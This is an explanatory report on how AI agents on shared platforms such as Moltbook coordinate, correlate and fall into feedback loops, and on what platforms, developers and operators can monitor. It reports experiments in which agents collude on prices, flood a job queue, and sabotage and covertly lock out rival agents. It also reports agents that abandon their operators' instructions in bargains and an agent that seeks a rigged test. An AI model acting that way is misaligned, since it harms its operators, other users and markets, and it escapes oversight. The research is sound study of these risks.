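# Coordination, feedback loops and gradual drift among AI agents on shared platforms

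## AI agents and the platforms they share

An AI agent is a language model (a system that takes in text and produces text) running in a program that lets it take actions over many steps, such as posting, editing or buying. Many agents now work on the same websites at once, for people who do not know each other, and usually nobody can watch them all. Small interactions between agents can add up. Agents may start responding to one another's output, a claim or a price movement may reinforce itself, or the habits of a whole population may shift over months, while each agent's record looks ordinary. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats these multi-agent risks as a separate class because interactions between many agents can create dangers that no single system has.

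Much of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from one website, Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026.

### What an agent consists of

Every agent is built around a model. The company that trains the model is its developer; Anthropic, for instance, develops the Claude models. A model runs only when a program sends it text, and it retains nothing afterwards. The other parts come from the operator, the person or organisation that sets the agent running and instructs it. Instructions are text describing the agent's job. Tools are commands the model can have the program run, such as fetching a web page or running code. Memory files hold what the program saves from one session for the next, and a schedule starts the agent when no one is present to do so.

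Operators on Moltbook usually put these parts together with OpenClaw, an open-source program by Peter Steinberger. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a program that runs continuously on the operator's machine and has three components. The "gateway" manages connections and executes tool calls. "Skills" are text files that each describe something the agent can do. The "heartbeat" is a timer that starts a checklist of recurring tasks, by default every 30 minutes. Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) explains that because OpenClaw runs on the operator's hardware, it can also reach the files there and connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal.

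At a typical wake-up, the program combines the instructions, the checklist, any saved memory and perhaps a page it has just fetched into one long text, which it sends to the model. The model replies with an action. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends the text back to the model. This cycle repeats until nothing on the checklist remains.

An instance is one running copy of a model. A thousand operators can each run an instance of the same model at the same time. The model is identical in every instance, but the text it receives differs. One instance may have spent a week reading about cryptocurrency and have access to a wallet, while another sorts a dentist's email and has never seen a forum. Chan and colleagues similarly note that instances of one underlying system can behave differently because they have different tools and prompts. It is easy to go wrong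 by forgetting either that the instances share one model or that each has its own history.

An instance of a model may be unable to tell which of its traits other instances share. The software blogger Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, reproduced a post by an agent whose output went wrong whenever it tried to explain the PlayStation 2's disc protection. The agent thought the fault affected only Claude Opus 4.5, the model it apparently ran on, but could not tell from its own history whether other instances had it too: "Maybe it is just me. Maybe it is all instances of this model." Willison suspected Anthropic's content filter, which would suggest that the fault affected all instances.

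### Shared platforms, messages and traces

A shared platform is any place where several agents can read each other's writing or see the effects of each other's actions. Forums are the most familiar kind. Posts accumulate there, so an agent that arrives late can read the earlier ones. On a wiki, agents edit the same page, so a later edit replaces an earlier one and most readers see only the current version. A code repository works similarly, but other programs run its contents, so one agent's change to a shared function can break software whose owner doesn't know about that agent.

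Markets reduce a great deal of activity to a few numbers, so a trading agent can react to a falling price without knowing who sold or why. Chan and colleagues point to the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading algorithms entered a destabilising loop, long before language models could trade.

Software stores for agents are a newer kind of platform. OpenClaw users share thousands of skills on a site called ClawHub, and a skill can contain scripts as well as written instructions. Installing a skill gives an agent a new routine that it may follow for months, whereas a forum post is just one more piece of text for it to read. Forums also link to these stores. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 48% of the links they extracted from Moltbook's first 40 days led to ClawHub, though much of this looked like automated comment spam.

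Agents on these platforms affect each other in two ways, through messages and through traces. An agent sends a message when it replies to another agent or mentions it by name. A trace is any record that an agent's action leaves on a platform, such as an edit, a price, a vote or a timestamp, and it is not addressed to anyone. For example, one agent's vote may move a post up the page, where a second agent finds it an hour later and copies its advice, although the two have not communicated in the ordinary sense.

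Anyone reconstructing events can see when one agent has replied to another, because the reply appears under the original post. Reading normally leaves no public trace, so if an agent acts on something it read, the public record may show two similar actions with nothing connecting them.

### Moltbook

Moltbook's founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, modelled the site on Reddit, a discussion forum where users vote posts up or down. Moltbook opened on 27 January 2026. Three days later, Willison captured its home page, which showed 32,912 agents, 22,046 comments and a line welcoming humans to observe.

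An operator brings an agent to Moltbook by sending it a link to skill.md, a file on the site's server. The agent reads the file, registers through the site's API (an interface through which programs send commands to a website) and sends its operator a claim link. The operator then confirms an email address and posts a verification code on X. The file also includes an instruction to add Moltbook to the agent's heartbeat. The agent then downloads a second file, heartbeat.md, at each visit and follows its steps, which are to check the feed and perhaps comment or write a post. The interval between visits was at least four hours at launch, and Moltbook cut it to 30 minutes on 5 February.

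Since agents fetch this checklist each time, whoever controls the server can change every agent's routine by editing one file. Willison worried in the first week about what would happen if the owner abused that power or an intruder took over the site. Ordinary edits can have large effects too. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured a 48% fall in daily posts after Moltbook redesigned the checklist around 1 March, although they had only four days of data from after the change.

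How much an agent remembers between visits is less clear. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that Moltbook agents have no persistent memory across sessions, but *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists agent-level memory among the features that distinguish Moltbook from earlier agent societies. The launch-week instructions required an agent to save at least the time of its last check. The amount of memory probably varies because operators can configure their agents differently.

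To publish on Moltbook, an agent sends a title, a text and the name of a topic community, called a submolt. Other agents can vote the post up or down, comment on it and reply to other comments, so the discussion forms a tree. The feed can rank posts by score, so votes help determine what later visitors read. Agents also collect "karma", a running measure of the approval they have received, and can follow one another or subscribe to submolts. On 25 February Moltbook added a small mathematical puzzle that an agent must solve before its post becomes public. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis of the site in the Brazilian magazine Exame, calls this a reverse captcha. Solving the puzzle is evidence that software is at work, but the article points out that a person can configure a program to solve it and post whatever that person likes.

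Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed price. The founders and their team were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). OpenAI had hired Steinberger, OpenClaw's author, the month before.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected data from the site's opening day to 6 October and counted 4.19 million posts, 19.6 million comments and 184,909 agents that had posted or commented at least once. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell to less than a tenth of that. At the end of the period, the site still received about 10,000 new posts a day, but only a few tens of new agents appeared daily.

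On 1 October, the site's own counter showed 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000 had a verified link to a human. Based on the count by De Marzo and colleagues, roughly one registered account in sixteen has ever written anything. Exame sampled 12,225 posts from June to September and found that ten accounts had written 52% of them, compared with 6% for the ten busiest accounts of the viral phase. Three of the accounts it examined posted about every three minutes, although the published limit is one post every 30 minutes. Exame could not establish whether they had exemptions or Moltbook had stopped enforcing the rule. Moltbook in October 2026 is therefore fairly small and heavily automated, but it remains a useful example because its pages are public and its record goes back to the first day.

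### Four observers

No one sees everything that happens on a shared platform. What each party can see depends on its position, and four positions come up repeatedly.

The company that runs a platform receives everything agents submit to it, but not normally the reasoning behind a submission, because the model can produce the text on the operator's computer or server, so that only the finished message arrives. There are accidental exceptions. Exame found 651 comments containing what looked like leaked instructions or drafts, some beginning with a note that the user wanted a short and genuine comment. A platform can also log requests to read its pages. In October 2026 the Instagram page of the No Kings protest movement went offline for about 90 minutes, and Meta's head of communications said that its systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts.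 The newsletter Garbage Day's *Meta just accidentally confirmed it's blocking Claude* reports that he also called the flagging of the account a mistake, and that a No Kings spokesperson disputed his explanation. Request logs hold more than the public pages do, but inferring from bursts of traffic what is reading the pages, and for whom, is error-prone.

Developers are better placed to see an agent's reasoning. When a developer runs its model on its own servers, each step of the agent's work passes through them, including the inputs and outputs. Chan and colleagues note that a developer may still choose not to keep the inputs, to respect its customers' privacy, and that some business customers get a service without logs. A developer also does not see the runs of other developers' models, or the copies of its own models that people download and run on their own hardware. On a forum where agents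 use models from several companies, each developer can therefore see the reasoning behind at most part of the conversation.

An operator can inspect its own agent's instructions, tools, memory files and session records more closely than anyone else can, but it sees only what everyone else sees of other operators' agents. It may not review even its own agent's records closely, because an agent that wakes every 30 minutes goes through 48 sessions a day, and the point of having one is largely to avoid supervising it.

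Outsiders, such as researchers, journalists and most regulators, work from public pages. The Moltbook studies show that these pages can reveal a great deal, but they leave gaps. The crawler that De Marzo and colleagues used captured nearly every new post in the launch weeks but only about 85% from June onward. Zerhoudi and colleagues had to piece together 41 old copies of Moltbook's files from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, to find out what instructions agents had been following. Outsiders usually don't know which model is behind an account either, since only 1.5% of agents name one in their profile.

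Suppose an agent posts a faulty fix for a common software error and forty other agents apply it overnight. Moltbook's records would hold the post, its votes and perhaps forty requests for the page, but not what the agents did on their own machines. Three developers might each have records of some of the forty runs, mixed with millions of unrelated ones. Each of the forty operators would find one broken program, and a researcher looking at the site would see a popular post.

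How does an episode like this start, and why do some grow while most fade? What would platforms, developers and operators have to record and share with one another for anyone to notice in time? Once someone has noticed, how far can they establish from the traces which agents acted together, what caused it, and who is answerable for those agents?

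## Coordination, and what looks like it

Suppose the forty agents that broke their operators' programs overnight all ran on the same model. They may have copied the faulty fix from the forum post, or the model may have learned it in training, in which case each agent would have applied it without opening the forum. The broken programs would look the same either way. We can distinguish the two cases by asking whether the agents would still have applied the fix without the agent that wrote the post. More generally, agent A coordinates with agent B if A would have acted differently had B been absent, and if that difference makes their actions fit together, for instance because they do the same thing or divide up a job.

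The test must remove B's traces along with B, since a post can influence readers long after its author has stopped running. Language models also choose their output partly at random, so a single rerun proves little. The test therefore has to compare how often A takes the action in question over many runs with B and many without. A does not need to know that B exists or to intend to help. An agent that finds and uses a file another agent left behind has coordinated in this sense.

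An agent may also act on a prediction of what another agent will do. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that sufficiently similar agents may need little communication, because each can predict the other's behaviour. If someone switches off agent B without agent A knowing, A will keep acting on its prediction unless it learns that B is gone. Nothing passes between the two agents, so this is not coordination by the definition above, though the results may be impossible to tell apart from those of coordination.

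### Five cases

Agents' actions can come to fit together in at least five ways.

| Case | Would A act differently without B? | What would change A's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | Yes | Cutting the channel they used to agree |
| Response to public traces | Yes, if B's traces go too | Hiding or altering the traces |
| Established convention | Usually not today, but yes if the earlier agents had never interacted | Moving A to a population with other habits |
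| One operator instructing many agents | No | New instructions from the operator |
| Correlated behaviour | No | A different model or a different input |

Agents are coordinating when they make agreements or respond to traces, and a convention results from earlier coordination. Agents that follow the same operator's instructions are only correlated. They have a separate row because someone planned the outcome and can be held responsible for it. Some examples of each case are hard to classify.

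Messages between agents don't prove that an agreement caused what they did next. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that could talk to each other and played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but everyone is worse off if all defect. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. The agents may have arrived at the strategy by talking, and then each worked out separately when to break it.

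Removing one agent at a time can mislead when agents respond to public traces such as votes. If forty agents vote for a post and A then follows its advice, A would probably have followed it with thirty-nine votes too. The voters made a difference together but not individually, so the test has to cover groups as well as pairs.

It is hard to tell whether a convention formed among the agents on a platform, because models also learn conventions in training. An agent that names the primary branch of a new code repository "main" is following a convention its model learned from human programmers' code, and it would do so even if no other agent existed. If agents on a platform had come to prefer another name by copying each other, a newcomer that adopted it would look much the same from outside. Observers need to know what the model does by default before they can recognise a convention that formed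 on the platform.

A single operator is a simple case as long as the instructions stay fixed. But if the operator reads B's results every morning and rewrites A's instructions accordingly, B affects A's behavior through a person, even though the two agents never communicate directly and no record on the platform connects them.

Correlated behaviour is easy to mistake for coordination when another agent wrote the common input. If the forty agents did copy the faulty fix, each responded to the agent that posted it but not to the others who copied it. In that case, the posting agent influenced forty agents, and the 780 pairs among those forty were merely correlated.

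### The same name and the same price

In several cases in Anthropic's report, agents with many options made the same choice. In an early version of a game-building experiment, 30 agents based on the same model started at once, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) named "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though they had no guidance on what to write about. When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

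The story titles are the clearest case of correlated behaviour, because the same title returned in separate runs, which copying within a workshop would not explain. The branch name is a little less certain, because agents that work on one repository can see each other's branches. Still, an agent that had seen the name would have had good reason to pick a different one. Running the thirty agents separately would show whether influence was needed to explain the result. If about 60% of them still chose "mvp-game-loop", then 18 out of 30 is what one would expect without any influence.

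Anthropic attributes the conformity to these agents' shared model, program and context. It expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they have different histories and don't all run on Claude, but it still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

The pricing experiments are harder to classify. Anthropic had three to eight agents play a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete by setting prices. Every seller paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, one of them proposed cooperation in the first round because "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

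Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too. The agents were probably responding to public traces, each reading the board and moving to its rivals' price. But sellers that run on the same model, with the same costs and goal, might also arrive at the same price without the board. Equal prices alone are not a sign of collusion, because in the textbook version of the game, competition between sellers of an identical product pushes every price down to cost, which here would be 10. Prices that stayed well above 10 would be a sign of collusion.

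If prices already agree in the first round, before anything is on the board, the agents cannot have copied them. The experimenters could also post a false price for one seller and see whether the others follow, or give the sellers different costs. Perrault and Wilder recommend such manipulations because many different mechanisms can produce the same cooperative behaviour. One of their designs varies whether the other agent will learn of a decision. A seller that keeps its price high only when rivals can see it is presumably counting on their reaction. Another design sets the agents' interests against each other. An agent that cooperates with its copies because they share its goals should then stop, but one that values the group's success for its own sake should continue. Perrault and Wilder caution that current models' behaviour in such experiments depends a good deal on how the task is framed,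 so a result from one market may not hold in another.

### Four agents and a scratch store

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) came close to running the test directly in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. They gave each agent in a group of four a short arithmetic task. Two of the tasks depended on each other, and the other two could be solved alone. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298 (34), and its partner those of 659838 (39). The final answer for both was the product, 1326, but neither agent had the other's number.

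Each agent could also use a store of named entries, which the prompt described as a place to keep intermediate work. The agent had at most 20 steps, and at each one it could list the names, read an entry, write an entry or submit its answer. All four agents shared one store, but no prompt mentioned other agents.

The team tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly in sets of 50 groups. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol without access to the original system. The two sides exchanged cryptographic fingerprints of their files before comparing results, to stop either side from adjusting its analysis afterwards. They did not follow this order for part of the main study, but they did for the follow-up experiments that provide the strongest evidence.

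In the most important of these, the researchers gave each agent a private store and left the prompt unchanged. With a shared store, both partners running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the right answer in 49 of 50 groups in the original set-up and 47 of 50 in the replication. With private stores, they did so in 0 of 50 groups in both, so their success depended on each other's traces.

A second follow-up experiment removed the half-sentence "check your workspace again before submitting" from the prompt. Agents on Astra read another agent's entry in 50 of 50 groups with those words and in 1 of 50 without them, again in both set-ups. Every partner looked at the store at the start, when it was still empty. The instruction made them look again after the other agent had written something, and it also made Astra's agents more likely to write at all. An operator could easily include such an instruction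 for reasons unrelated to other agents.

Models differed widely in how often their agents read each other's entries. Agents on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in all 40 valid groups of the original study, those on Claude Sonnet 5 in 2 of 50, and those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. The results differed mainly because agents on some models rarely wrote anything down. When the researchers put the missing halves into the store beforehand, Sonnet 5 pairs succeeded in 48 of 50 groups in one set-up and all 50 in the other.

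Abrahamsson and colleagues found no sign that agents wrote their entries for anyone else to read. Astra's agents saved their half in every group, whether the store was shared or private, which looks like ordinary note-taking. Of the 381 agents that had a partner and had read another agent's entry, only 21 mentioned another party in their recorded reasoning, and none of Astra's 100 did. Agents can evidently coordinate through a shared file, apparently without knowing it.

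The replication also produced a false positive. With prompts the second researcher had worded independently, agents on GPT-5 nano read other agents' entries in 17 of 50 groups, yet no pair solved its task. In 61 of the 76 reads, the agent had requested an entry it wrote itself, often under a generic name such as "calc" or "temp", but another agent had since overwritten it. After the researchers excluded these reads, 2 of the 17 groups remained. Anyone counting reads across agents in a log would need to make the same correction.

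The rates depend heavily on the set-up. Under the second researcher's wording, Astra's pairs succeeded in only 13 of 50 groups. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, and the task named both halves of the calculation, so partners usually knew what to look for. Unacquainted agents on a forum would have less in common.

### Riedl's measure of synergy

On a live platform, nobody can test for coordination by rerunning the same period with some of the agents removed, so it would be useful to detect it from the agents' behaviour alone. Riedl (2025) proposes a statistical measure for this, based on information theory, in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*.

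The starting point is mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the amount by which knowing X reduces one's uncertainty about Y. If X₁ and X₂ are the current actions of two agents and Y is something that happens later, the information they jointly carry about Y has four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Unique₁ + Unique₂ + Redundant + Synergistic

Unique information is available from only one of the agents, redundant information from either, and synergistic information only from both together. For example, suppose two people each toss a fair coin and Y is whether the coins match. Seeing one coin doesn't help an observer predict Y, but seeing both is enough to know it.

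Riedl applied this to a guessing game. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know the size of the group or each other's guesses, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, they raise and lower their guesses together, and the total keeps swinging past the target. To succeed, some agents must change their guesses while others keep theirs.

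One of Riedl's tests takes each pair of agents and calculates how much synergistic information their current guesses carry about their next ones. Another looks at the group's error V, the difference between the total and the target:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

S is positive when the current error predicts the next round's error better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. That sum counts redundant information several times, so S can be negative even when there is synergy.

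Small samples can produce apparent synergy by chance, so Riedl compared the results with null models made from shuffled data. One kind of shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to each other, which preserved each agent's pattern but broke the alignment between agents.

He ran 200 groups on GPT-4.1 under each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules, the second added a persona for each agent, and the third also added an instruction to think about what the others might do. After corrections for bias, both tests found synergy under all three prompts. Only groups given the third prompt also showed stable behaviour that carried information about the group's error. Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better.

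The evidence for synergy comes from pooling hundreds of groups. On the test based on group error, only about 3.5% of individual groups differed from shuffled data at the usual 5% level, no more than chance would produce. A measure that barely detects synergy in single laboratory groups would be a poor way to flag one suspicious group on a forum.

Synergy also differs from influence. Riedl and Rosas (2026) note in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that perfectly synchronised or cloned agents can provide only redundant information. The measure would therefore correctly find no synergy in agents that all pick the same branch name, but it would also find none in a cartel whose members all charge the agreed price, even though they are plainly coordinating. An operator could create synergy between two agents that have never affected each other by scripting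 their posts to reveal a message only when taken together. The measure is good at identifying complementary roles, but it does not establish whether A would have acted differently without B. Its result depends on choices the theory leaves to the analyst, such as which outcome to predict and how far ahead.

### Acting alike without contact

Agents that have no influence on each other can still fail together. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave groups of four agents a task that penalizes acting alike. Each agent decided whether to participate, and the group's loss was (f − 1/3)², where f is the fraction that participated. The agents could not communicate or see each other's choices. If each agent participated independently with probability 1/3, the expected loss would be about 0.056.

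The prompts also contained an identifier, a long random number like those databases attach to records, which had no bearing on the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash still mostly behaved as if they were using it to make a random choice, participating when the number fell in the lowest third of the possible range. This worked well as long as every agent had its own identifier, with losses between 0.041 and 0.051.

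When all four agents received the same identifier, 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's were unanimous. Independent choices at the same rates would have made about 19% and 22% unanimous. The loss rose to 0.21 for Sol and 0.19 for Gemini, which is worse than if nobody had participated (0.111). The average rate of participation stayed about the same, so a check on any one agent would have found nothing wrong. The agents' choices were clearly correlated, even though each agent was a separate call to the model and would have chosen the same way without the other three.

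Separate identifiers did not always help. A common type begins with its creation time, which for identifiers created in 2026 puts the number about 1/157 of the way through the range. That is well below a third, so about 95% of Sol's agents and 93% of Gemini's participated, and the losses reached 0.385 and 0.368. The problem was mainly a bias that every agent had, rather than statistical correlation.

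Ezaki and colleagues also told the agents to choose at random and independently of the others. With a shared identifier, 61% and 69% of groups were still unanimous, compared with the 18% and 40% expected from independent choices. Giving each agent its own random number between 0 and 1 worked much better, and all 768 answers followed the number correctly. Using models from different companies may not be enough to prevent this agreement, since Sol and the Gemini models gave the same answer to the same identifier 91% to 95% of the time. But the study did not test mixed groups, and its agents made single decisions without tools or memory.

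### The arithmetic of correlation

Four agents can do only so much damage, but correlation matters more as numbers grow. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive the relevant formula for agents that compete for a limited resource. Suppose N agents each act with probability p. A single agent's choice has variance p(1 − p), and if the choices are independent, the variances add up to Np(1 − p). If every pair of agents has correlation r, each agent's choice also varies together with those of the N − 1 others, which adds N(N − 1)r p(1 − p). The variance of the total is therefore

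Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

If 1,000 agents each request a service half the time, they make 500 requests per round on average. With r = 0, the variance is 250 and the standard deviation is about 16. With r = 0.05, the variance is about 12,740 and the standard deviation is about 113. If the service can handle 550 requests per round and the totals roughly follow a bell curve, independent agents overload it less than once in a thousand rounds, while the slightly correlated agents overload it in about one round out of three.

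Adding more agents doesn't remove this variation. With a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation stays near 11% of the population however many agents there are, compared with 0.05% for a million independent agents. The formula also gives a rough estimate of the correlation in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues. Sharing an identifier multiplied the loss by 3.5 to 3.8, and the maximum for four agents is 4, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.8 to 0.9.

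Mori and Johnson ran an experiment in which three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request a unit of a limited resource. They report overload in 72.5% of rounds for larger models and 53.8% for smaller ones, compared with 31.25% if four agents each toss a coin to decide whether to request one of two units. They attribute this largely to similar reasoning, but correlated choices can't be the whole explanation. With four agents and two units, an overload takes at least three requests, so a rate of 72.5% implies an average of at least 2.2 requests per round, which is more than the two units available. The agents also saw how many had made requests in earlier rounds, so they may have been responding to each other's past requests. Other settings varied along with model size.

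A correlation of 0.05 between agents is very hard to see by watching only two of them. If each acts half the time, they make the same choice in 52.5% of rounds instead of 50%, and an observer would need about 1,600 rounds before that difference reached two standard errors. But someone who saw the total for all 1,000 agents would notice swings of a hundred or more within a few rounds.

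## Feedback loops between agents

The 1,000 agents in the last example chose from scratch in every round, so one overload did not make the next more likely. On a real service it might, because an agent whose request fails will probably try again, and the retry adds to the load that caused the failure. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which agents' outputs become part of their later inputs.

### Loop gain

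The simplest model of a loop follows one quantity x, such as the number of requests waiting, from one round to the next:

x(t+1) = g x(t) + e

In each round, the loop multiplies the current quantity by the loop gain, g, and then adds an outside input, e. With g = 0.9 and e = 1, a quantity that starts at 0 grows to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and levels off at 10, where the tenth lost in each round equals the 1 added. In general, the quantity settles at e/(1 − g), so a gain of 0.99 with the same input would take it to 100. A loop with a gain below 1 can therefore amplify its input many times over and still settle at a fixed level.

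With g = 1.02, x grows by 2% per round even if nothing more enters (e = 0), so it doubles every 35 rounds. Doubling takes 17.5 hours if the agents act every 30 minutes, and just over a second if they act 30 times a second.

When several agents form a feedback loop, the loop's gain is the product of their separate responses. Suppose one selling agent always charges 5% more than its rival, and the rival always charges 2% less than the first. Each round multiplies both prices by 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029, so they double about every 24 rounds. If the rival undercut by 6% instead, the factor would be 0.987 and both prices would slowly fall. Neither agent has an instruction to raise or lower prices over time, and nobody could work out the direction from one agent's instructions alone.

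These loops are reinforcing, because a rise leads to a further rise. In a balancing loop a rise leads to a fall, as when agents stay away from a busy service, and g is negative or the loop pulls x back towards a target. Balancing loops usually steady a system, but they can overshoot. Suppose several agents can all see how far a total exceeds its target, and each removes a quarter of the excess. Four agents together remove exactly the excess, but ten remove 2.5 times as much, which leaves the total below its target by 1.5 times the original excess. The gain is then −1.5, and the swings grow in every round. Something similar happened in Riedl's guessing game whenever the agents all reacted in the same way. The size of a loop's gain can therefore pass the danger point because more agents have joined, even though no agent has changed its behaviour.

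*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats feedback loops as one of several "destabilising dynamics". Game theorists usually ask which equilibrium a group of agents will reach and whether it is a good one. Hammond and colleagues argue that this approach can be too static, because agents that respond to each other may never reach an equilibrium. One then has to study how the whole system moves. The system may cycle. The report cites work showing that automated bidders' bids can fail to settle at what the bidders think the goods are worth, even in auctions whose rules reward honest bids. The system may also be chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start lead to quite different results, or a small outside change, such as the arrival of some new agents, may push it abruptly into another state. Most of this theory comes from small abstract games and simple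 learning programs, and in early 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaos among the most advanced AI systems. Of the dynamics they describe, feedback loops are the one for which there is now evidence from language-model agents.

### Routes on a platform

On a forum, the most familiar feedback loop comes from ranking. Upvotes raise a post's rank, so more agents see it and some of them upvote it too. Downvotes are supposed to balance this, but Moltbook's agents hardly use them. De Marzo and colleagues found that downvotes made up 0.31% of 13.5 million votes there.

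A feedback loop can also form when an agent reads back its own claim. The agent posts the claim, other agents repeat it, and the first agent later finds it again, now apparently from several sources. Similarly, a note in a shared memory file shapes how the next agent does its job and what that agent adds to the file. Retaliation can form a loop too. If one agent undoes another's work and the other responds in kind, each response provokes the next.

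The best field evidence for a reinforcing loop comes from a small public wiki. In June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit the wiki, and they used it to help each other with a timed test. It had no index, so an agent looking for a page had little to guide it except a list of the latest edits. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, examined every case in which an agent wrote on a page that was new to it. They found that agents chose each page roughly in proportion to its share of the 100 most recent lines in the list. Each edit put the page back at the top of the list, which made the next agent more likely to choose it.

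Pages that were easy to see also tended to have many authors already, so agents might have been choosing pages for their popularity rather than their visibility. To separate the two, the study compared pages that had attracted similar numbers of agents, and found that a page with ten lines in the list was eight times as likely to be chosen as a page with one. Among pages with similar numbers of lines, those with a few earlier authors were about 2.3 times as likely to be chosen as those with hardly any, but additional authors made no further difference. The record shows only what was available to agents, so it cannot confirm what they read.

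A very simple model reproduced the result. The simulated agent starts a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picks one of the last 100 lines at random. Since the other 74% of visits go to existing pages, each visit leads to 0.74 more on average, and the average page attracts about four agents. The model predicted that 0.5% of pages would attract at least 40 agents, and in the real data 0.7% did. So a loop with an average gain well below 1 can still produce a few very popular pages, even if nothing about them is special. This loop only redistributed attention, because OpenAI's test determined how many agents arrived, but loops that generate new activity can do more harm.

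### A flooded job queue

Anthropic published two experiments in August 2026 in which agents generated this sort of activity. In one, it asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that sent the system requests to take their jobs 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

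This looks like a reinforcing loop, in which requests fail because the system is busy, agents respond by sending more, and the system becomes busier. However, Anthropic presents the result as another example of its agents' conformity and does not report how the request rate changed over the run. If every agent chose 30 requests a second before seeing any request fail, the flood was correlated behaviour with no loop in it. Checking whether agents raised their rates after rejections would help distinguish the two, as would measuring how often an agent sends requests when it has the system to itself. The agents apparently wrote the programs to get their jobs through, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they were responding to congestion.

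Network software often waits longer after each failed attempt, which brings the gain of a retry loop below 1. Waiting longer would help much less if the agents start at a rate the system cannot handle and all restart at the same time. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for using the system, but expects its success to depend on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to cooperate.

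### Three agents and one program

The other experiment was based on something Anthropic had seen in real use. In each episode, Anthropic started three instances of the same model and told each to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. Each instance had its own virtual machine, and the program was on a fourth. None of the agents knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and watched what happened over four hours.

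With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work while protecting their own, and their methods became more aggressive and sometimes covert. Much of this was defence from each agent's point of view, since something kept breaking a program that its operator had told it to deliver. But the other agents took that defence as evidence of hostility, which kept the loop going.

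How the conflict ended depended on the model. Anthropic classed a settlement as force if one agent locked the others out, passivity if all but one gave up, and a truce if all three agreed to it. Agents on Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end within the four hours. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. In some Mythos episodes, an agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce.

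The task and the machines were the same throughout, so the differences probably come from how each model responds to interference. An agent that takes a broken program as an attack tends to retaliate more aggressively. In many episodes that ended well, the agents realised that the others just had conflicting instructions, then cleaned up, apologised and asked for a human to step in. Anthropic does not think this ability simply improves with general capability, because the more capable models were often also quicker to lock the others out.

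The operators may not have wanted a truce either. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest, and the losers gave up their own tasks, so two of the three operators would have come back to find that their agent had bargained away their instructions. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had looked for a test that would seem neutral but would probably favor it. All three agents in an episode ran on the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent that offers a truce would fare against one that keeps escalating. And since Anthropic built the conflict into the instructions, the results don't measure how often such conflicts occur.

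*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) found that maintenance bots on Wikipedia had undone each other's edits for years, long before there were language-model agents. These bots were much simpler programs that followed fixed rules. A bot that restores its own version whenever another bot changes it does not escalate or negotiate, so the loop has a gain of about 1 and can continue until a person notices. Anthropic's agents could raise the gain by escalating and lower it by negotiating.

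### Why conversations on Moltbook die out

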